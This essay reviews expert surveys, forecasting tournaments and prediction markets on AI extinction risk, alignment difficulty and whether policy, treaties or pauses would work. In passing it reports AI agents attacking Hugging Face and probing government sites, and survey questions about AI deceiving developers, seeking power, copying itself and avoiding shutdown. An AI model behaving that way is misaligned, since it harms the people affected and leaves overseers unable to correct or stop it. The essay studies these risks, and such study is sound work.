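AI Impacts' next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, collected answers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median for the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In the three versions of the question together, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. Its doubling therefore overstates how much researchers' fear of extinction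 grew. The answers are also nearly two years old, and Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample.

Forecasts of when AI will arrive depend even more on wording. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify, and the survey paper does not claim to explain it fully.

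An open-ended question can give a different impression. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict a median estimate of 10%, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more from day to day about false information or inequality.

### Who answers, and how much it matters

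The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. If worried researchers are more willing to answer, the results will overstate the field's concern.

Katja Grace, who leads the project, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents to attract people with little interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Women and people who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond. Women expected less extreme outcomes than men, while people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of risk than others, so the two biases partly cancel out.

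Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who have given a subject so little thought are unlikely to have joined a survey to raise the alarm about it.

That result rebuts the charge that activists inflated the median. But people who had hardly considered the question gave the same typical answer as everyone else, so 5% may be what people say when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, but thinks they are still worth having because they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

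A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, tried to put a size on the remaining bias. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about 1.5 to 1. Suppose that 40% of respondents are concerned and that concerned people were 1.5 times as likely to respond. The true share would be

(40 / 1.5) / (40 / 1.5 + 60) = 31%

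If they were instead less likely to respond, by the same factor, the true share would be 50%. An error of this size would not change the overall finding that the profession is worried, but it could easily move a median between 5% and 10%. This is another reason to give little weight to the change between 2023 and 2024.

### How hard researchers think alignment is

None of these extinction questions separates technical failure from political failure. The AI Impacts surveys come closer with three questions, included since *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), that are based on an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that if a machine's objective leaves out something people care about, a machine that is very good at pursuing that objective may sacrifice that thing completely. Respondents rate how important this problem is, how valuable it is to work on it today,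 and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI.

In 2023, more than half of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI. But Grace and colleagues found that respondents did not generally consider work on it today more valuable than work on other problems. A reader of the newsletter thezvi suggests that researchers may think alignment is intractable, either for now or in principle. They might instead expect human-level AI to be so far away that later researchers will have better tools. These explanations imply very different chances of technical success, and the ratings are consistent with all of them.

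A rating of difficulty also cannot be converted into a probability. People often solve harder-than-average problems given enough time, and alignment only has to be solved before somebody builds a system that could cause a catastrophe. A researcher who expects such a system in 2098 could call alignment very hard and still be optimistic about solving it.

In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, according to Portfolio. Considering the next 30 years, 46% thought powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for AI that makes it easier to spread false information.

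Surveys of safety specialists have mostly asked which research is most promising, not whether all of it together will be enough. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research out of five for importance and for tractability, meaning how easy it is to make progress. It multiplied the two ratings to score each area's promise. Monitoring AI agents, for example, scored 4.67 × 4.22, or about 19.7 out of 25. Forecasting AI capabilities scored highest, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities.

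These are mostly ways of finding out that a system is dangerous. They could support oversight or give governments a reason to act, but they wouldn't change the system's goals. The ranking is also uncertain, because some of the highest scores came from only four raters. A high tractability score means that another year of work would probably achieve something. A rater could give every area a high score and still expect the work as a whole to finish too late.

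### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. He emailed about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5 instead of giving probabilities.

The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted human-level AI sooner than the other group, who saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

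The average ratings suggest which beliefs matter most:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce human-level AI or better | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

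The groups hardly differ over whether advanced AI will want to preserve itself, but they differ much more over whether people could turn it off, a question closer to oversight than to alignment. That was also the main disagreement in the health economist's survey of 42 readers. The second row shows another possible reason for low estimates of risk. Someone who thinks that current methods will never produce such powerful systems can be relaxed about catastrophe without having any confidence in alignment. The column for safety researchers should be read with caution, because every average in it is a multiple of one seventh, so it probably represents only seven people, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

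Many respondents didn't know the basic ideas of safety research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Another 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which the paper's abstract misreports as the share who "had heard of" it.

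Field argues that unfamiliarity may cause much of the scepticism. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The link between knowledge and overall concern was weaker. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

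He tested whether information changes opinions by giving each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about powerful technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and 24 of the 111 respondents dropped out before the final part of the survey. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

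### An audience at Harvard

An hour of argument had more effect at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. Audience members estimated the risk before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) could match both estimates for 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

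They adapted the general extinction question from AI Impacts and offered seven ranges as answers. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer at all. The changes depended on how much people already knew about the subject:

| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
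|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have learned something that the experts already knew, or they may be easier to persuade, whether or not the speaker is right. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody in the audience heard an equally good speaker argue the opposite case. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the argument they had just heard, although the poll was anonymous. The decline among experts comes from two people.

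These figures also aren't representative of the public or of Harvard. The audience chose to attend a talk about a book that warns of human extinction from AI, and even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement.

Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This is the most useful part of the study for separating technical work from policy, because it removes most of what governments might do. The answers are therefore close to the probability that technical work and the companies' own caution fail, together with the risk of misuse. But the audience didn't also estimate the risk without that assumption, which would have shown how much of the risk they expected policy to remove. Comparing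 their 50.5% with the 16.2% from AI Impacts wouldn't show this, because the two groups differ in much more than the wording of the question.

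## Surveys and forecasts of whether policy will work

The Harvard audience estimated the risk assuming that outsiders would mostly leave AI companies alone. There seems to be no survey of how likely experts think laws, treaties or pauses are to prevent an existential catastrophe. The 2020 survey of safety researchers came close, but its question combined governance with technical safety.

Most estimates address whether governments will adopt a policy, not whether anyone will enforce it or whether it would prevent a catastrophe. Estimates of a policy's effects usually assume that it is adopted and enforced, and they concern harms much smaller than extinction.

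### Ratings of particular measures

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists, out of 303 invited, on 27 measures that AI developers could take. The specialists rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They gave no probabilities. The table shows how many agreed for each risk, from least to most.

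| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Red lines that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

These percentages are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how much risk each policy would remove. All 76 experts could agree that audits are effective even if each expected them to prevent only one disaster in twenty. The last measure is the closest to a pause, and its lowest level of support was only about half of respondents.

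Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions isolate the measures' effect but leave out much of what can go wrong. For example, European law already requires incident reporting, the highest-rated measure, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits to the duty. It warns that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind.

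At least 91% of respondents considered every measure technically feasible. People from industry, who would have to carry out the measures, might have been less confident that the measures are practical, but they made up only 8% of respondents, compared with 17% of those invited.

*New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, is mainly of historical interest. It reports that in 2023, 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society overwhelmingly supported practices such as independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. This shows what experts wanted companies to do, but not whether companies would do it or whether it would be enough.

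Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people with knowledge of AI governance in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project, as developing cheaper malaria vaccines would be in global health. The survey was meant to help funders and others decide how much to focus on each goal. Rethink Priorities put the findings in a separate document with rules about sharing. Even a complete ranking of the goals would not show how likely any of them is to prevent a catastrophe.

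### Harm with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of mitigation. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm from 24 risks over the following five years in two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

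| Source of risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

On these averages, mitigation removes nearly half of the risk from misalignment and more than half of the risk from competition. Those fractions can't be assumed to hold for P(doom), because catastrophic harm here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-wide damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina caused losses that large. Measures that prevent many disasters of that size might do little against an AI system capable of killing everyone.

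The second scenario also includes companies' own efforts, so better alignment research would count as mitigation, as would better laws. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that details, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor people's answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

The probabilities themselves look high compared with those from another panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Based on the panel's answers, if such an event happens, there is about a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives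 roughly a 16% chance of an AI-driven event of any kind by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Part of the difference may come from the intangible harms in the Delphi definition and from the use of means instead of medians. The reduction between the two scenarios therefore seems more informative than the probability in either one.

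LEAP also asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this kind by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

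The difference of eight percentage points probably overstates what a pause in AI development would achieve. Progress could be slow because the science turns out to be hard, in which case nobody would know how to build the dangerous systems. Under a pause, companies might know exactly how to build them and be waiting for permission, which seems more dangerous.

### Forecasts of treaties and limits

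Forecasts of whether policies will be adopted are easier to find, because people can eventually check them. The LEAP survey included a question about when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and are scored on accuracy, has several questions about limits on AI. Its collection *Forecasting AI Futures* includes two about a treaty between the United States and China. Manifold has a market on a much stronger measure, *Will there be an international moratorium*.

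| Event | Date of forecast | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial release | May–June 2026 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | October 2025 | 26% before 2030, 40% before 2035, 50% before 2040 | Metaculus |
| US and China are party to such a treaty | October 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | Metaculus |
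| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | June 2026 | 9% before 2029 | Metaculus |
| US restricts computing capacity | June 2026 | 40% before 2050 | Metaculus |
| International moratorium on frontier AI | March 2026 | 23% by the end of 2033 | Manifold |

The exact terms of the forecast matter a great deal. On 12 June 2026, two days after the LEAP survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as a restriction under the survey's terms, because Anthropic had already released the models, so the forecast was still open. But a single restriction on one system could meet the terms, even though it might do nothing about the next system.

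Panel members who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for one. They also pointed to European enforcement powers due to begin in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. Panel members disagreed a good deal, which the median does not show. An earlier paper on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts across its questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

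Forecasters gave signing the treaty a probability ten percentage points higher than membership by 2030. A government can sign a treaty and then fail to ratify it. Even membership is a low bar, since a treaty that only monitors AI development would count. In July 2025, forecasts on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) stood at 19% for 2030 and 30% for 2035. By October they had fallen to 16% and 25%, but only 22 people had made forecasts, so a few people changing their minds could explain the drop.

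The moratorium market has the strictest terms in the table. It requires a binding or enforced treaty, policy or set of coordinated national policies that halts the training of frontier systems above some threshold, or imposes strict limits clearly meant to prevent human-level AI. Its 23% seems too high, since Metaculus forecasts give about the same chance that, by 2035, the United States and China will join any treaty that at least monitors AI. Other countries could agree on a moratorium without them, but it would cover few of the leading developers. The market has had very little trading, which may be why the price has not been corrected.

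None of these figures supports Omar's 90% for a worldwide ban, though he set no deadline. They also aren't estimates of the chance that policy succeeds. If the 16% for treaty membership by 2030 is right, such a treaty has a 50% chance of being properly enforced, and a properly enforced treaty has a 25% chance of being enough to prevent a catastrophe, then the chance of all three is 0.16 × 0.50 × 0.25, or 2%. The 50% and 25% are invented, because no forecast in the table provides them.

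A treaty also has to arrive in time. Bristol AI Safety Centre's *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS* tries to forecast whether the United States, its allies and China will recognise the danger before an international agreement can no longer meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction. The questions in the table use calendar dates instead, so Metaculus would count a treaty signed in 2034 as a success whether dangerous systems appeared in 2050 or had already appeared in 2032.

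### Enforcement, and the response to a disaster

Forecasts seldom cover enforcement separately. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, included it in a broader question about AI governance in a survey that ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. Respondents used a slider to show how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035 (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). The scale went from each major country having its own competing framework to all major countries following common rules with enforcement mechanisms.

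On a scale where 100 meant full coherence, the median answer was 29 and the mean was 32. More than 80% of respondents chose a score below 50. The score measures how far along the scale a respondent expects the world to be, not the probability of enforced common rules, so someone could choose 29 and be certain that full coherence will never happen. The sample was narrow. CFR recruited its own members and those of partner institutes, and among respondents who gave personal details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older.

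More than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and a similar share expected this of a binding treaty. In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that over 70% call an accident the most likely trigger for change. This goes further than the full results, which show what respondents think an accident would do, but not that they consider one likelier than other triggers.

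In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 78% chance that the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. An earlier reading of Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) was 75%, from 23 forecasters. These forecasts are consistent with the CFR survey, since governments could coordinate better after an accident and still do too little. But they count against the hope that a large accident would lead to an effective ban, on which the Crucial Scenario depends. Forecasters may judge "insufficient" differently, however, and governments in a world where AI has already killed a million people were probably less competent than average to begin with.

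### Pauses by companies

In June 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that one of the three companies would announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size, citing safety reasons, by the end of 2025. A pause of any length would count. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which used the same terms, stood at 12% at one point.

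*Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. This would probably have failed the test, because it did not cover all large training runs. Later that month, the company stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. This second pause comes much closer to passing the test.

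The pauses don't show that forecasters were wrong about 2025, but anyone who took 2.5% to mean that such pauses were almost unthinkable would have been surprised within a year. The pauses also show that a "yes" would have been weak evidence about existential risk, since OpenAI stopped voluntarily, can resume, and has no power to stop its competitors.

Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its voluntary pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Cappelen and colleagues give the same reason for not pausing when they describe AI development as a race.

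### What governments had done by October 2026

A forecaster who predicted that the European Union would adopt its AI Act would have been right in 2024, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet enforced. In July 2026 a new law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. New York has also adopted a law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

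The June order against foreign access to Anthropic's models went further, because a government used a legal power to restrict specific systems. It shows that the United States can act quickly. It is weaker evidence about whether policy can reduce existential risk, because a rule based on users' nationality still lets the company develop the models and Americans use them.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on what the White House calls superintelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes it as voluntary. The accord provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues rated audits among the highest of the measures they considered, but on the assumption that the law required them and a competent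 regulator supervised them. Neither is true of the accord's audits, so those ratings aren't evidence that the accord will work.

Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This would not satisfy the Metaculus question about an agreement to limit frontier development, because it neither limits AI nor enforces a limit. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits* is easier to satisfy. It requires official talks to produce a commitment to a shared technical safety benchmark or evaluation framework by the end of 2027. The document has to refer to a specific framework, so a general promise to work towards safety is not enough.

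Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a dialogue rather than a negotiation. Each side would share how it assesses particular dangers and what it does to reduce them, give regular updates, and perhaps commit to making contact when something urgent happens. Such talks could go well for years without changing any of the treaty forecasts. Their main benefit might be technical, if engineers in one country learned from the other's tests how to detect a dangerous system.

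## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

People who answer a survey usually answer once, without hearing anyone else's reasons, and lose nothing if they are wrong. In a forecasting tournament, participants return to the same questions over weeks or months, criticise one another's reasons and compete for rewards for accuracy. In a prediction market, participants trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 30 cents, someone who gives the event a 50% chance expects to profit by buying it, and their buying pushes the price up. The price can therefore serve as a rough estimate of the event's probability.

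### Why a bet on extinction can't pay

Tournaments usually score forecasts by a rule that makes honesty the best strategy. Under the Brier rule, a common choice, a forecaster who gives an event the probability q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. For someone who believes that human extinction has a 10% chance, the expected penalty is

0.9q² + 0.1(1 − q)²

Suppose a forecaster who believes extinction has a 10% chance reports a probability q and is penalised by squared error. Their expected penalty is 0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9q², which is smallest at q = 0.1, their real opinion. But after an extinction nobody would be left to impose the penalty, so only the 0.9q² term matters, and it is smallest at q = 0. Someone who cared only about the score would therefore answer 0% whatever they believed. The same reasoning should push the market price of a contract that pays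 out on extinction towards zero. Many forecasters no doubt answer honestly anyway, though not because of the reward.

Most questions about existential risk also concern the period up to 2100, which few participants will live to see. The Forecasting Research Institute, which has run most of the research in this area, has tried rewards that don't depend on the outcome. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. Organisers can check those predictions immediately, but the bonus for them rewards people for knowing what other participants think, even when those participants are wrong.

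### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Over four stages, participants made forecasts alone and later argued about them in teams. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. Extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Neither group persuaded the other much, even though they had worked together for months and had a financial incentive to be persuasive. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) notes that they often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the near future but still disagreed about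 extinction.

These forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they matter now mainly because people can begin to check them.

### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
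|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results probably reflect a single surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models, so they are weaker evidence for favoring the experts' 3% estimate for extinction than four separate tests would be. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on some questions about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.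 The experts seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This rule is a poor guide to existential risk because it would put the chance of extinction at zero every year and score perfectly until extinction happened.

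The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts gave it 9%.

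The underestimate of AI progress is relevant to the institute's newer forecasts. In its 2026 panel survey, the median expert's estimate of the risk of mass death from AI was eight percentage points higher if progress up to 2030 was rapid than if it was slow. Someone who moved 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would therefore have to raise their estimate of that risk by 1.6 points. The tournament's results don't provide a basis for a similar adjustment to the chance that alignment or regulation works, because none of the answers published so far concern either.

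### Eight weeks of argument

When the institute published the tournament's results in July 2023, some readers suspected that participants had been too busy with other questions to absorb the arguments about AI. The institute had already run a follow-up in April and May that gave the subject much more time. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement.

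For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, wrote out their reasons and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes a future in which a large and prosperous population has permanently lost control to AI.

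| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

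The gap between the groups' estimates narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Many participants said that the project's arguments hadn't caused their change of mind. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. A better outlook for policy seems to have lowered these three participants' estimates more than eight weeks of debate with sceptics did.

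The table also shows that a low estimate for this century doesn't necessarily reflect confidence in engineers or governments. Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100, and even the sceptics thought severe harm quite likely over 1,000 years, a result that 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights. "Severe harm" is a much broader category than existential catastrophe, since it includes a halving of the population or a collapse in reported wellbeing. Still, part of the apparent disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about when harm would occur.

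The sceptics thought people would probably solve alignment and control. One of them argued that AI experts underestimate the value of "very good but not perfect guardrails". The sceptics also doubted that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and thought that killing everyone would be very difficult. The concerned group replied that many capable people had worked on alignment and made little progress. They also worried that safety measures become harder to agree on if countries and companies expect the best AI systems to bring great economic or strategic advantages.

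Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they doubt that misunderstanding explains the lack of agreement. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out a notable gap. The concerned group's own summary began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned group's case, although they made the opposite claim themselves, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Soares and Carlsmith had disagreed about the same point.

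Another commenter thought the sceptics' resistance was strong evidence against the argument. The commenter wrote that if an argument with many steps doesn't persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the poor record of such arguments. The later accuracy check weakens this objection, because it found no connection between forecasting skill and beliefs about long-term risk. The failure to converge is at least as much a reason to doubt that discussion alone will produce a reliable number as it is to doubt the argument.

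### Measuring what an answer would change

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Most would have an answer by 2030. The institute scores a question by the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect its answer to remove. Let U be the catastrophe and C a "yes" to the question. Uncertainty about an event with probability p is its entropy,

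h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the event is certain or impossible. The score is

1 − [P(C) × h(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × h(P(U | not C))] / h(P(U))

A question scores 0% if its answer wouldn't change the person's estimate, and 100% if its answer would reveal with certainty whether the catastrophe will happen.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives a question a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower their risk estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Their uncertainty before the answer is h(0.25) = 0.811. Their expected uncertainty after it is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769, which is about 5% lower, so the question scores about 5%. At least half of the people in each group had a question that scored 5–10% or more.

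A related measure is how much learning the answer to a question would narrow the disagreement between two people. One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would on average reduce the gap between them only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Both groups also thought it would be highly informative to learn whether people they respected had changed their minds, perhaps because this would signal important new evidence.

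### Which questions matter most

McCaslin and colleagues used the same score in their conditional-trees study. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They promised interviewees $1,000 for any question that proved to be among the most valuable. Eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 concerned experts then rated a selection of the questions in detail. On average, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

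The table shows average scores for the questions most relevant to technical work and policy. McCaslin and colleagues used somewhat different categories.

| Question | Kind | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, no AI system passes tests of both general ability and alignment | Technical | 14.7% | 0.4% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | Technical | 3.0% | 1.6% |
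| By 2030, a leading laboratory's AI is found to have acted deceptively | Technical | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention to safety | Mixed | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | Mixed | Not asked | 6.3% |
| By 2030, governments involve AI in controlling nuclear weapons, or it becomes a main worry of nuclear experts | Political | Not asked | 0.7% |
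| By 2030, there is an AI arms race without a clear leader | Political | 0.4% | 0.3% |
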